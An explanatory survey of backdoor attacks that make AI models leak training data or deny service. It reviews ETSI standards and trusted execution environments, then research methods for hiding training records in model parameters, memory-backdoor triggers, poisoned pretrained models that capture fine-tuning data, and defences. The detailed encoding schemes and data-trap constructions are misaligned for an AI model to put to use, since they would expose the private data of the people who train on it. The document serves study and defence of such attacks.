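# Backdoor attacks on training-data confidentiality and on availability in AI hardware deployments, and the role of trusted execution environments

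## The threat as standards bodies state it, and the terms it uses

A backdoor in an AI system is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants before or during deployment and that stays dormant until a chosen input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. It can sit in the model, in the code that trains the model or in the chip that runs it. The best-known backdoors make the model give a wrong answer, but a backdoor can also leak the training set (the data from which the model learned its parameters) or cause a denial of service, making the system unavailable, too slow or too costly for its legitimate users. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that protect code and data even from the machine's operator, are one available protection for AI deployments.

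### A sentence from 2022 and its source

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), written by an industry group within the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, mentions both harms and TEEs together. Clause 7.2 summarises a passage from an earlier ETSI report. According to this summary, the passage discusses hardware-related issues, including TEEs and backdoor attacks. These attacks can expose the training data and "can result in a denial of service attacks" [sic]. ETSI does not claim here that a TEE stops either harm, but anyone who reads the summary without the earlier report will think ETSI attributed both harms to backdoor attacks.

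Clause 4.3.8 of ETSI's earlier report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), covers deployment, which means putting a trained model into use, and inference, which means running it on new inputs. ETSI mentioned the trusted execution environment (TEE) only in the general description at the head of the clause, as one architectural choice among several. It wrote that a TEE may protect the core of a system better but may not match the speed of generic processors or GPUs (graphics processors, which also do much of the computation in machine learning). Under confidentiality, ETSI named backdoors as the main vulnerability of deployed models, because they can expose the training set. It also listed them under integrity, because a trigger can force a false result, but not under availability. For denial of service, it named evasion attacks, in which the attacker modifies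 an input so that the model misjudges it, and gave disguised malware as the example.

In its summary of the 2020 ETSI report, the 2022 group moved denial of service from evasion attacks to backdoors. It mentioned the TEE alongside two attacks, whereas ETSI had mentioned it in a remark about speed. It also described a passage mostly about models as hardware-related, although ETSI had expressly put a full analysis of hardware threats outside the scope of its report. In a smaller change in the same direction, it said attackers were already using hardware deployments, whereas ETSI had said they were exploring them.

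In 2022 ETSI still knew of no TEE for specialised AI chips, so work had to move to a general-purpose processor to be protected. ETSI reported that running everything inside a TEE was too slow, so Slalom, a system from Stanford University, ran part of the computation on a GPU outside the TEE and checked the results.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) replaced the 2020 text but kept its arrangement almost word for word. It still pairs training-set confidentiality with backdoors, denial of service with evasion, and the TEE with a possible loss of speed. The main addition to the clause is a warning that the spread of neural co-processors and similar chips could encourage people to use machine learning where it is unsuitable. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for the 2022 report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI*,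 still lists it as active and most current.

The citation is faulty, but the idea behind it may still be right, and other passages in ETSI's documents give it some support. In a later clause on types of attack, ETSI notes, as it did in 2020, that a backdoor may be used to redirect resources or degrade performance, which could lead to catastrophic failure. ETSI also uses the phrase "catastrophic failure" for loss of availability. In 2022 it listed both disclosure of secrets and denial of service among the effects of hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. These passages do not demonstrate the idea. ETSI cites no experiment for the remark on degraded performance. For models that leak their training data on an attacker's instructions, it relies on Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov's *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017),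 which it cites in the clause on training, not the one on deployment.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

ETSI describes AI security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability throughout a system's life. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. A hospital that uses a model to read scans loses confidentiality if an outsider finds out, by querying the model, that a particular patient's scan was in the training set. Integrity is the accuracy and completeness of information and of the methods that process it. It fails if a small mark in the corner of a scan makes the model classify a tumour as healthy tissue. Availability means that authorised users can access and use the system on demand. For an emergency ward, at least, the model is no longer available if it takes an hour to read a scan that it used to read in a second.

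The exact definition of availability matters for backdoors that slow a model down. In 2022 ETSI borrowed a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that requires "timely and reliable access", and by that definition a model that answers too late has failed. In its clause on training, ETSI also stretches the term to cover poisoned data that leads to wrong results. The reason, given in its clause on testing, is that a model that does not meet its specification is not providing the service. This is probably also why ETSI puts evasion under availability. A malware detector that lets a disguised program through has failed at its function, and the program may then disable the machine. Most engineers would call the detector's failure a loss of integrity.

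The field has not settled on its terms. ETSI has a separate document on AI threat terms because, according to AI Standards Hub's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, people share no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI. NIST's voluntary taxonomy has headings for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. A backdoor that an attacker plants through poisoned data to extract training records would fall under both poisoning and privacy.

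### Why a backdoor takes two actions and poisoning one

ETSI divides the lifecycle of a machine-learning system into nine stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, build, training, testing, deployment, results and updates. During training, software runs the model repeatedly on data with known answers and adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, until accuracy is acceptable. Testers then try the model on data they held back from training. After deployment, users send new inputs, and the parameters normally stay fixed until the next update. ETSI lists confidentiality problems at only two stages, training and deployment. This is plausible, since information about the data passes into the parameters during training and outsiders can query the model after deployment.

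Poisoning a model means corrupting its data, learning algorithm or parameters so that it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker acts during training and needs to do nothing afterwards. Under ETSI's definition of a backdoor, the attacker embeds a special pattern during training and must then supply, at inference, an input designed to trigger the hidden behaviour. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the model or by other means.

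Backdoors are hard to find because they depend on a later trigger. A model that poisoning has made worse across the board will also do badly on held-back test data, but a model with a backdoor can pass because the testers do not know the trigger and their data will almost certainly not contain it. ETSI describes a similar case in which an attacker modifies the learning algorithm so that it gets certain samples wrong but still performs correctly on the client's test set. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to supply the trigger after deployment, which gives whoever controls the model's inputs and outputs another chance to intervene.

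The two-stage rule does not fit every case. In discussing upgrades, ETSI describes backdoors that are triggered by an update to the model or its parameters, without any specially designed input. It also classes replacing an entire deployed model as poisoning, although this happens after training. A definition based on dormancy fits these cases better. Under that definition, someone plants the behaviour before or during deployment, and it stays inactive until an input or an event such as an update triggers it.

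### Where a backdoor can sit

An attacker can start with the training data or the training code. ETSI considers false or mislabelled items very hard to detect because training sets are very large and often come from many sources. In federated learning, where participants train on their own data and a central party combines the results, any participant can skew the combined result. Malicious code gives an attacker more control than malicious data because the code handles every training example. ETSI warns about third-party components and cloud services in training, but it sees only generic security issues at the software-build stage. This is arguably too relaxed, because tampered training code could enter at that stage.

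Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. ETSI points out that in this kind of transfer learning, the fine-tuned model (the student) can inherit backdoors from the pretrained model (the teacher), so the student can contain a backdoor even if the developer's own data and code are clean.

The deployed weights (the model's parameters) are files, and someone with write access can alter or replace them after the model has passed every test. ETSI likens this to a traditional cyberattack. A traditional defence is for the owner to compute a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if they change, and sign it. The hash can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the owner computed it.

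Many companies take part in producing the chips that AI models run on, and in 2022 ETSI noted that outside design tools and untrusted foundries create opportunities to insert a hardware trojan at various steps. A trojan has a trigger and a payload, like a backdoor in a model, and its designer usually keeps the trigger away from the circuit's critical paths so that it rarely activates. Signed hashes offer little protection at this level. ETSI argued, with some hedging, that compromised hardware would also compromise the integrity check and allow selective leakage of AI data. Owners also cannot count on being able to patch a circuit as they would patch software.

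### What the attacker knows

ETSI grades attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. An attacker with zero knowledge knows only the system's inputs and outputs. One with partial knowledge also has a limited understanding of its internal design, and one with full knowledge understands the design completely. Researchers more often grade attacks by access, on a scale that roughly matches ETSI's. Black-box access lets the attacker see only the model's answers, while white-box access also exposes its parameters.

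An attacker with zero knowledge of a machine-learning system can still learn a good deal by querying it. In ETSI's description, membership inference establishes whether a given record was in the training set, and model inversion works back from a prediction to the input behind it. Attackers can also learn about the system itself through model extraction, which ETSI illustrates with 2016 research that effectively reproduced a system's functionality.

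In ETSI's example of a zero-knowledge attack on training, the attacker adds synthetic inputs to the training data, with labels that encode information about the original records. The model learns these pairs and later outputs that information when given the same inputs, which makes the attack a backdoor in the full two-action sense. Someone who has never seen the data could hardly write such labels, so the example seems to require the attacker's code to do the encoding wherever the data is held.

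According to ETSI, an attacker with some knowledge of the parameters can instead hide information in parameter bits that the model does not use. This leak has no trigger, and the attacker has to obtain the parameters and read them, so it is not strictly a backdoor by ETSI's definition, although the damage to confidentiality is the same. An attacker with partial or full knowledge can also tamper with the learning algorithm. In clustering systems, which group unlabelled data, such an attacker can cause what ETSI calls denial of features by reversing the weights on the most informative features so that the system can no longer use them. ETSI describes no attack that requires full knowledge. Full knowledge presumably makes attacks more precise, since an attacker with the complete design can rehearse on a copy.

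These grades describe one attacker at one moment, but a backdoor attack has at least two stages. Planting the backdoor may require deep access to the training process, while activating it may require only the trigger and an ordinary user account.

### What a trusted execution environment is

A TEE is a hardware-isolated area that runs alongside the normal system. The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several virtual ones) and the operator cannot read its code and data or alter them unnoticed. In 2022 ETSI described these guarantees as holding, at least in part, even against a malicious kernel or an operator with root access. A remote party can check which software is in the TEE through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies that software. Each processor vendor has its own design, mostly incompatible with the others, and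 there is no generally accepted definition of a TEE. ETSI's list of TEE functions includes isolation, the confidentiality and integrity of code and data, attestation, provisioning and sealed storage, but not availability. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) likewise lists resilience against denial of service separately from isolated processing. A TEE does not fix vulnerabilities in the software it runs, and ETSI wrote that ideally only processes already checked and found free of vulnerabilities should run there.

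## Models trained by malicious code to store and release their training data

A training program has to read every record in the training set, and it produces parameters that the owner plans to publish or put online. An attacker who writes the program can make it store records in those parameters, which leaks them without opening a network connection or copying a file. The model still does its job and passes its tests. The attacker later recovers the records by reading the parameters or by sending the model chosen inputs.

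### Leaks that need no backdoor

Even models that nobody has tampered with leak information about their training data. Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training set, works best when a model is much more accurate on its training data than on new data.

Model inversion works back from a model's prediction to its input. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's recommended drug dose and some of the patient's details can use a dosing model to estimate a missing detail. Inverting a face-recognition model can produce a recognisable face for a given person, but this face represents everything the model associates with that person and may not match any training photograph. Inversion also works for people whose records were never in the training set, though usually less well.

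Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text by accident. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how attackers use prompts to make a model repeat such passages, and cites exact training examples that researchers recovered from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the experiments in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), networks memorised rare, random sequences long before their performance on held-back data stopped improving, so avoiding overtraining by stopping at that point does not prevent memorisation.

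Accidental leaks of this kind are by-products of ordinary training, so the attacker can get only what the model happens to have kept. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) compared membership inference to a side channel and their own attack to a covert channel. A side channel gives information away unintentionally, as when the time a computation takes depends on a secret key, whereas someone builds a covert channel to carry information. With malicious training code, the attacker chooses which records to store and how to encode them, and can extract far more data than accidental leaks would reveal.

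### Hiding records in the parameters

Song and colleagues say they were the first to study learning algorithms written to leak the training set. Their attacker supplies the training code but never sees the data or the training run, and gets access to the model only after the owner has accepted and released it. They tested the attack on CIFAR10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes), two collections of face photographs, postings from 20 internet newsgroups and film reviews from IMDB. The image models were neural networks with between 460,000 and 880,000 parameters, and the text models were simpler linear classifiers that use word counts.

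The most direct method uses the low-order bits of each parameter. In these experiments, each parameter was a 32-bit number, and its last bits had little effect on its value. The malicious code trains the model normally, then overwrites those bits with compressed and encrypted training records. For most of the datasets, Song and colleagues could overwrite nearly 20 of the 32 bits before accuracy suffered. An attacker who has the parameter file can read the bits back without error.

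On the newsgroup postings, this method stored about 57 million bits, equivalent to 70% of the training set, and changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The share was this high in large part because text compresses well and the classifier had 2.6 million parameters for only about 11,000 documents. The CIFAR10 model could hold 8.3 million bits, less than 1% of the 1,228 million bits in the uncompressed training images.

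Low-order bits are also easy to disturb, since anyone who rounds the parameters erases the message. Two other methods put the data into parts of the numbers that the model actually uses. Both work by changing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Developers routinely add a further term to the loss, called a regulariser, for example to keep the parameters small. The malicious code adds a term of its own:

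total loss = prediction error − λ · |ρ(θ, s)|

Here θ is the list of parameters, s is a list of secret values such as the brightness of each pixel in some training images, ρ is the correlation between the two lists, and λ sets the weight of the hidden task. Training reduces the loss by making the parameters rise and fall with the pixel values. After training, the parameters are roughly a stretched copy of the images, and the attacker rescales them to the normal range of brightness.

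Sign encoding stores one bit in the sign of each parameter, where a positive value means 1 and a negative value means 0. The added term penalises each parameter whose sign is wrong. A greyscale pixel takes up eight parameters, compared with one in correlated value encoding, so the model holds an eighth as many images, but the copies can be much sharper. The method works less well for text. Song and colleagues represented each word with 17 bits, and one wrong bit produces a different word, so the recovered reviews contained many wrong words.

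None of these methods involves a trigger, so, like ETSI's example of unused parameter bits, they are not strictly backdoors.

### Getting records out through the model's answers

For an attacker who can only query the model, Song and colleagues used the backdoor that ETSI gives as an example, in which malicious code adds synthetic training inputs whose labels encode real records. The inputs can be as simple as images that are black except for one pixel. Because the labels have no relation to the inputs, the model has to memorize the pairs, and neural networks have enough spare capacity to do this while also learning their intended task. The code generates the inputs by a fixed procedure, so once the model is online the attacker can recreate them, submit them to the model and read the secret bits from the labels it returns.

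The malicious code changes data augmentation but not the training algorithm. Data augmentation is the common practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its items, such as mirrored photographs.

The table compares the four methods on two image tasks, CIFAR10 and classifying faces by gender. Without an attack, the models were 92.89% and 97.44% accurate, respectively. "Error" is the average difference per pixel between the original and the recovered greyscale image, on a scale from 0 to 255.

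| Method | Attacker's access | Recovered from CIFAR10 model | Accuracy change (points) | Recovered from face model | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Parameters | 8.3 million bits, exact | −0.14 | 9.2 million bits, exact | −0.11 |
| Correlated values | Parameters | 455 images, error 29.9 | −1.80 | 200 images, error 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Signs | Parameters | 56 images, error 3.5 | −0.58 | 25 images, error 0.15 | +0.01 |
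| Synthetic inputs | Answers only | 25 images, error 7.6 | −0.69 | 17 images, error 11.4 | −0.50 |

The attacker recovered seventeen faces from a model that answers each query with a single bit. Song and colleagues point out that even one recovered medical image would be a serious breach. Accuracy fell more on a harder task, dropping by 3.7 points when they stored 44 images in a model that tells 530 people apart. An attentive owner might notice that drop if there was a model trained without the malicious code to compare it with.

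On text, the query attack recovered the first 100 words of 26 newsgroup postings almost perfectly. That test made the generous assumption that the attacker knew the exact vocabulary of the training set. When the attacker used a word list compiled from public sources, recovery of the postings remained good, though one classifier lost up to 2.5 points of accuracy. On the film reviews, quality dropped sharply once the code added noticeably more synthetic documents than there were real ones.

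Song and colleagues also varied the size of a face model while keeping the number of synthetic inputs at 11,000. The smaller versions did the official task about as well as the larger ones, but stored the hidden labels much less accurately. An owner who uses a larger model than the task needs therefore gives an attacker extra capacity to store data.

### How much a model can carry

The capacity of low-order-bit encoding is the number of parameters times the number of spare bits in each. A model with ten million parameters and 16 spare bits per parameter can hold 160 million bits, or 20 MB. A CIFAR10 image in colour has 32 × 32 pixels of three bytes each, or 3,072 bytes, so the model can hold about 6,500 uncompressed images. Sign encoding would fit about 400 images into the same model, and correlated-value encoding would fit approximate copies of about 3,250.

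Each parameter has sixteen spare bits only if the owner stores parameters as 32-bit numbers. Developers now often use 16 bits or fewer, which leaves less room in each parameter, but models have also grown. A billion parameters with one spare bit each would still hold 125 MB of data.

The limit is much tighter for an attacker who sees only the predicted class. A classifier with c classes can give at most log₂(c) bits per answer, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. One colour image of 3,072 bytes contains 24,576 bits, so the attacker needs about 7,400 queries to retrieve it. In practice the code would use three whole bits per answer, which raises the number to 8,192. Song and colleagues needed only about 2,000 queries per CIFAR10 image because they reduced the images to greyscale with 16 levels of brightness.

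The model must also learn a synthetic input for each of those queries. A hundred colour images would require about 740,000 synthetic inputs, nearly 15 times the size of the CIFAR10 training set, and training would take correspondingly longer. The owner can also slow retrieval by limiting queries. At 1,000 queries a day per account, retrieving one image would take over a week, although an attacker with many accounts could go faster.

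### An index that retrieves chosen samples

These limits apply to a service that returns only a class label. Many services return a score for every class, and *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses all the scores at once. The malicious code trains the model simultaneously to classify ordinary inputs and to output a piece of a stored training image when it receives a trigger. The trigger contains an index that specifies the sample, patch and colour channel the attacker wants. The attacker runs through the index values and joins the patches into complete images.

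A classifier with 100 classes outputs 100 numbers per query, enough to encode a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in one colour channel. For CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10, an attacker can recover one colour image with 27 queries, using nine patches for each of the three colour channels. An attacker who saw only the predicted label would need about 3,700 queries. Returning only labels would presumably defeat this version of the attack, but users who need the scores would lose them.

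The team's most detailed figures come from tests on individual models, not from the federated setting the attack now targets. A vision transformer (a type of image network) with 21 million parameters stored 2,000 CIFAR-100 images with a structural similarity of 0.98 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.92 at 5,000 images and about 0.74 at 12,000. Older convolutional networks stored only 100 or 200 images, at similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

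The transformer's accuracy fell from 71.4% without the backdoor to about 62% with 2,000 images stored, while the convolutional networks lost two points or less. The transformer's loss is large for an attack that the researchers describe as having minimal effect on performance, though an owner who had never trained a clean model might attribute it to a difficult dataset. The researchers' claim of "exact" recovery also seems too strong, since the copies blur as their number grows.

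Models that output images are more exposed. A segmentation model, which marks regions of an image, such as a tumour in a brain scan, produces an output as large as its input, so the attacker can retrieve a whole image with one query. Luzon and colleagues extracted an entire set of about 3,000 brain scans from such a model. They reported a 3% loss of performance on a medical segmentation dataset.

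For language models, the trigger is a fixed phrase followed by a short code computed from the index. The team fine-tuned a model of 783 million parameters on programming exercises and had it store up to 10,000 of them. About 96% of the recovered programs were similar to the originals, according to ratings by a second language model. The fine-tuned model's success rate on the official task fell from 31% to 28%. Recovery was much weaker for general instructions and answers. With 5,000 samples stored, only 27% were recovered nearly identical in meaning, according to a numerical measure of sentence similarity. Luzon and colleagues report in their 2026 presentation that success with language models falls as the attacker steals more samples.

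The use of an index comes from earlier work by the same group. Amit, Levy and Mirsky had found that a network can learn one task when run forward and another when run in reverse, which they called the transpose attack. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of parameters. Swapping the rows and columns of every table (the transpose) and applying the layers in the opposite order turns the same parameters into a second network that runs from output to input. The malicious code trains the forward network to classify and the reverse network to turn an index into a stored sample.

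Testing the model's predictions can't reveal the stored data because it doesn't involve running the reverse network. A prediction service also runs the model only forwards, so an attacker needs the model's parameters to extract the data. With a memory backdoor, the attacker can extract data through ordinary queries.

### When an attacker controls the code but cannot send data out

All these attacks assume that the attacker's code runs on the private data but cannot send the data out directly. On an ordinary machine with an internet connection, malicious code can simply upload the training set, so the attacker has little reason to hide it in a model. The attack becomes worthwhile when the owner has taken precautions against such uploads.

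Song and colleagues had in mind the case of Algorithmia, a marketplace for algorithms that let customers run other developers' training programs on their own data. It advised customers with sensitive data to use only programs that it had cut off from the internet. Researchers had also proposed cloud services in which a secret training algorithm could output only a trained model. In both arrangements, the data owner accepts unknown code because the platform confines it and lets only the trained model out. An attacker can also get in without a marketplace, by tampering with a software library or a ready-made system image that the owner trusts.

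Fine-tuning has made the situation more common. According to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), practitioners increasingly download open models, fine-tune them on private data and put the result online, often running program code that came with the parameters. In the attack it describes, malicious logic in that code looks like part of the model's architecture. During fine-tuning it picks out secrets by fixed rules and makes the model memorise them, and the attacker later recovers them by querying the public service. A company could do all of this training on a machine with no network connection and still lose the secrets when it deployed the model. (An attacker can also tamper with the downloaded parameters alone and leave the code clean.)

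Federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals send only updated parameters to a central server, is a less obvious target for this attack. Luzon and colleagues assume that the server is malicious and distributes the altered training code. In each round, the server targets one participant, reads the stored samples out of that participant's update and leaves the update out of the shared model, whose accuracy doesn't change. Sending only model updates doesn't prevent this attack, because the update itself carries the samples. The attack requires that the server can examine each participant's update separately and that participants run the server's code without checking it carefully.

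The attacker also needs access to the finished model. Song and colleagues assume that the owner publishes the parameters or opens the model to queries. If a bank trains a fraud detector and uses it only internally, an outside supplier of the training code could not recover the hidden data without some other access. The assumption is therefore most realistic for public models and paid prediction services built with third-party code, and for collaborations in which one party supplies the code and also receives the results.

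### What erases or detects the hidden data

Data hidden in a model's low-order bits is the easiest to remove. Song and colleagues suggest that the owner replace those bits with random noise before releasing the model, which destroys the hidden data. The attack uses these bits because they have almost no effect on accuracy, so replacing them does little harm to the model.

The researchers also examined whether stored data changes the distribution of a model's parameters. In an honestly trained network, the values form a bell curve around zero. Encoding data in correlated values visibly changed the curve, and sign encoding moved the parameters closer to zero, much as a common regulariser does. The query attack left no visible change because the training algorithm had run normally. To detect even the visible changes, an owner has to know what the curve should look like for that model, and an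 owner who relies on another party's training code often doesn't.

Song and colleagues left open whether compressing a model would remove hidden data. Owners compress models anyway to save memory, by quantisation (storing parameters with fewer bits) or pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little). *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that compression is not a dependable defence. Its attack, GradLock, writes training samples into selected parameters and controls which of those parameters can change during training. The samples remained recoverable after quantisation and pruning, although both ruined data stored by simpler methods.

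*(A)iSpy* (2026) explains how a message hidden in a model's parameters can survive noise, pruning and further fine-tuning. Its malicious software sits between the training program and the machine, and leaks not the training data but the settings of the training run, which can be a trade secret. It spreads each piece of the message over many parameters, so their small contributions still add up to a readable signal after individual parameters change. Spreading leaves room for less data, so it suits a short list of settings better than a collection of images.

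For memory backdoors, the team tested a filter that measures the entropy of the model's inputs and outputs, which is roughly how varied or unpredictable their values are. Triggers made of plain geometric patterns have far lower entropy than photographs, and the filter separated them perfectly in tests on CIFAR images. A stealthier trigger hides the index in a few pixels of a normal photograph. Checking the input for this trigger hardly did better than guessing, but checking the output worked almost perfectly, because the model outputs a patch of an image, which doesn't look like a set of class scores. Models with the stealthier trigger stored images less faithfully, and the trigger largely failed on convolutional networks.

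These results are encouraging for classifiers whose owner monitors the traffic, but they don't apply to an attacker who has the parameters and can run the model privately. The filter also hasn't been tested against triggers designed to evade it, which the team expects others to develop. For language models, the team recommends removing random-looking strings from prompts but reports no test of this. Removing duplicate passages from the training text, a usual remedy for accidental memorisation, doesn't help because the malicious code creates the repetitions during training.

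Song and colleagues advise data owners to demand to see the training code and understand what it does, and Luzon and colleagues also call for inspection of training code in federated learning. An inspector would be looking for an extra term in the loss or an extra step in data augmentation, both of which are normal in honest code. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* reports a small, preliminary user study in which most participants failed to detect or question a malicious training pipeline. Owners who can't rely on inspection can limit what any training code can store, for instance with differential privacy, which caps the influence of each record on the parameters.

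## Pretrained models altered to capture the data used to fine-tune them

An organisation that writes and checks all its own training code can still leak its data if it starts from a pretrained model that someone else has altered. The attacker publishes the altered model, the victim fine-tunes it on private data, and the attacker later reads the finished parameters or queries the finished service. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted about half a million of them in early 2024, and anyone with an account could add more. Safer file formats reduce the risk that a downloaded model runs hidden code, but Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy Backdoors* that these backdoors are in the parameters themselves, which nobody can check by reading them.

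### How one training step copies an input into the weights

After each batch of examples, a training program computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In one common building block, this step is a scaled copy of the input, and Feng and Tramèr (2024) exploit this in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*.

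The building block is a single linear unit:

h = ReLU(w · x + b)

Here x is the input, for example a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights with one weight per pixel, and b is a single number called the bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the unit is active, raising the weight wᵢ slightly raises h by xᵢ times as much, and raising b raises h by the same amount. If g is the rate at which the loss L changes with h, the chain rule gives:

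∂L/∂wᵢ = g · xᵢ  and  ∂L/∂b = g

The gradient for the whole list of weights is therefore g · x, the input multiplied by one number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, subtracts this gradient times a step size η:

w_new = w − η · g · x  and  b_new = b − η · g

The attacker chose the original w and b, so anyone in that position can work out both changes and divide one by the other:

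(w_new − w) / (b_new − b) = x

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.9, and η · g is 0.5. The weights fall by 0.10 and 0.45, and the bias falls by 0.50. Dividing each weight change by the bias change gives back the pixel values. If an input doesn't activate the unit, ReLU is flat there, so the weights don't change. If two inputs in the same batch activate it, the attacker gets a mixture of the two.

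Earlier attacks on federated learning used the same division, but in federated learning a malicious server receives each update as it happens. Someone who publishes a model sees only the final parameters, after thousands of updates. By then, later inputs would normally have mixed with the first one.

### A unit that fires once and then shuts

Feng and Tramèr's solution is a unit that stops working after it has captured something. They call it a data trap and compare it to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory. If the trap has captured an input x̂, its value for a new input x, before ReLU, is:

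(w · x + b) − η · g · (x̂ · x + 1)

If the subtracted part is large enough, the total is negative for every later input. The unit then outputs zero, its gradient is zero, and the captured record stays in the weights until training ends. The attacker can ensure the bracket is always positive by arranging for input values to lie between 0 and 1. It is harder to make g large and positive, because the loss must rise steeply when the unit fires.

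To achieve this, the attacker connects the unit to the model's output through a very large weight. When the trap fires, its signal outweighs the rest of the model and makes it predict an essentially random class. That class is usually wrong, so training forces the unit's output sharply down, which shuts the trap. With C classes, the random class is right with probability 1/C, in which case training opens the trap further and other inputs overwrite the record. The chance of failure is 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand.

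The attacker sets the bias so that few inputs fire the trap. The fraction that do must be greater than one divided by the dataset size, or the trap may never fire, and much less than one divided by the batch size, or several inputs in the same batch may fire it. With 10,000 images in batches of 64, that range is wide, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of the private data. The experiments made this step easier than it would be in practice, because Feng and Tramèr calculated the thresholds from the fine-tuning data. They set the thresholds loosely enough for about ten inputs to fire each trap, to imitate an attacker who estimates them from similar public data.

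The first test used a small three-layer network and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 64 traps. By the paper's formula, perfectly set traps would capture about 58 images. Most of the reconstructions shown in the paper are indistinguishable from the originals. An attacker who wants a certain kind of image can use a similar picture as a trap's starting weights. Images captured this way had backgrounds much like those of the pictures used.

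### Traps in transformers

Transformers split an input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and small patches in images. Feng and Tramèr use the model's first attention layer, which combines information across tokens, to compute an average that identifies the whole sentence or image. Without this average, a trap would capture single tokens from many different inputs. Each trap in a family responds to one position in an input whose average matches, and the whole family fires and shuts together.

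They built this into two widely used models, the image model ViT-B/32 and the text model BERT, and fine-tuned all the parameters with SGD for 12 epochs (passes through the data). They list 16 sentences recovered from BERT after it was fine-tuned to sort questions into 50 types, equal to about 0.3% of the 5,452 training questions. Thirteen reproduce a training question in full, some with stray words or punctuation at the end. One is a jumble of several questions, and two can't be traced to a single source because many questions had set off the trap. When the attacker also controlled the final layer and the model used the simpler ReLU function throughout, the list grew to 32 sentences, most of them complete. The vision model yielded recognisable greyscale copies of training images at a quarter of the original width and height.

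The traps lowered a ViT's accuracy on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, from 95.0% to 82.6%. Part of the loss came from the model's reduced size. The traps take up several layers and 320 of the 768 numbers that represent each token, and the smaller working model that remained reached 91.3% with the traps inactive. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could offset the loss by publishing a larger model, which is plausible but untested. They used fewer traps than there were classes, since a trap that fails to shut can ruin a transformer. They report only runs in which the model didn't break down, and assume that a victim whose fine-tuning failed would try again with other settings.

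### Reading the traps through queries, and differential privacy

An attacker with white-box access can read a captured record directly from the weights, while one with black-box access first has to reconstruct the weights from the model's outputs. This is possible because a shut trap doesn't respond to normal inputs but still responds to abnormal ones, such as images with negative pixel values. The attacker sends inputs in which every value but one is zero, and varies that value to find where the output starts to change. That point gives the ratio of the bias to one weight. Repeating this for every pixel recovers all the weights up to a common scale, which is enough to reconstruct the image. Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 image from the small network this way in under 10,000 queries. They didn't do this with a transformer, and a service that accepts only ordinary image files would presumably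 block the queries.

Black-box membership inference is much easier. The attacker builds a unit that responds only to one chosen record, so the weights connected to the unit change only if the victim trains on that record. Comparing the model's scores for the record before and after fine-tuning then shows with certainty whether the victim trained on it.

Feng and Tramèr used this kind of unit to test training with differential privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise. The parameter ε measures how much the result may reveal, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The proof of this protection assumes a worst case in which one weight changes only if a particular record is present and the attacker watches every training step. Many developers consider this assumption too pessimistic and accept ε values of 8 or more.

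A backdoored model can leak most of what the proof allows in the worst case. Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned the last layers of a small image network on CIFAR-10 and calculated what an attacker could learn from the finished model alone. The leakage came to between 64% and 73% of the ε that the proof allows. The guarantee held, but most of the safety margin developers had assumed was gone. Feng and Tramèr conclude that loose settings are unsafe when the starting model comes from an untrusted source. The fine-tuned networks reached only 36% to 52% accuracy on a ten-class task, so the experiments show how close leakage can come to the proven limit rather than how a useful service would behave.

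### Poisoned models that reveal only who was in the data

Wen and colleagues pursue a more modest goal that needs less control over the model. Their attacker already has a list of candidate records and wants to know which ones the victim used. Earlier attempts to strengthen membership inference mostly poisoned the victim's own data. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that such poisoning helped the attacker, while ordinary backdoors made less difference. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits Wen and colleagues with moving the attack from the fine-tuning data to the pretrained weights. The move matters because developers usually curate their private data carefully.

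For image models, the attacker trains the published model to make large errors on the candidate records. Fine-tuning corrects the errors on records in the victim's data, but much of the error on the others remains. This method did not work well on language models, so the attacker instead trains them to memorise the candidates. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the records in the victim's data, while its memory of the others fades. In both cases the attacker also trains on ordinary data to keep the model useful.

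The table gives the share of true members that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. CLIP is a model that links images with text, and GPT-Neo is a small language model with 125 million parameters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power and memory because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices. QLoRA combines LoRA with low-precision numbers.

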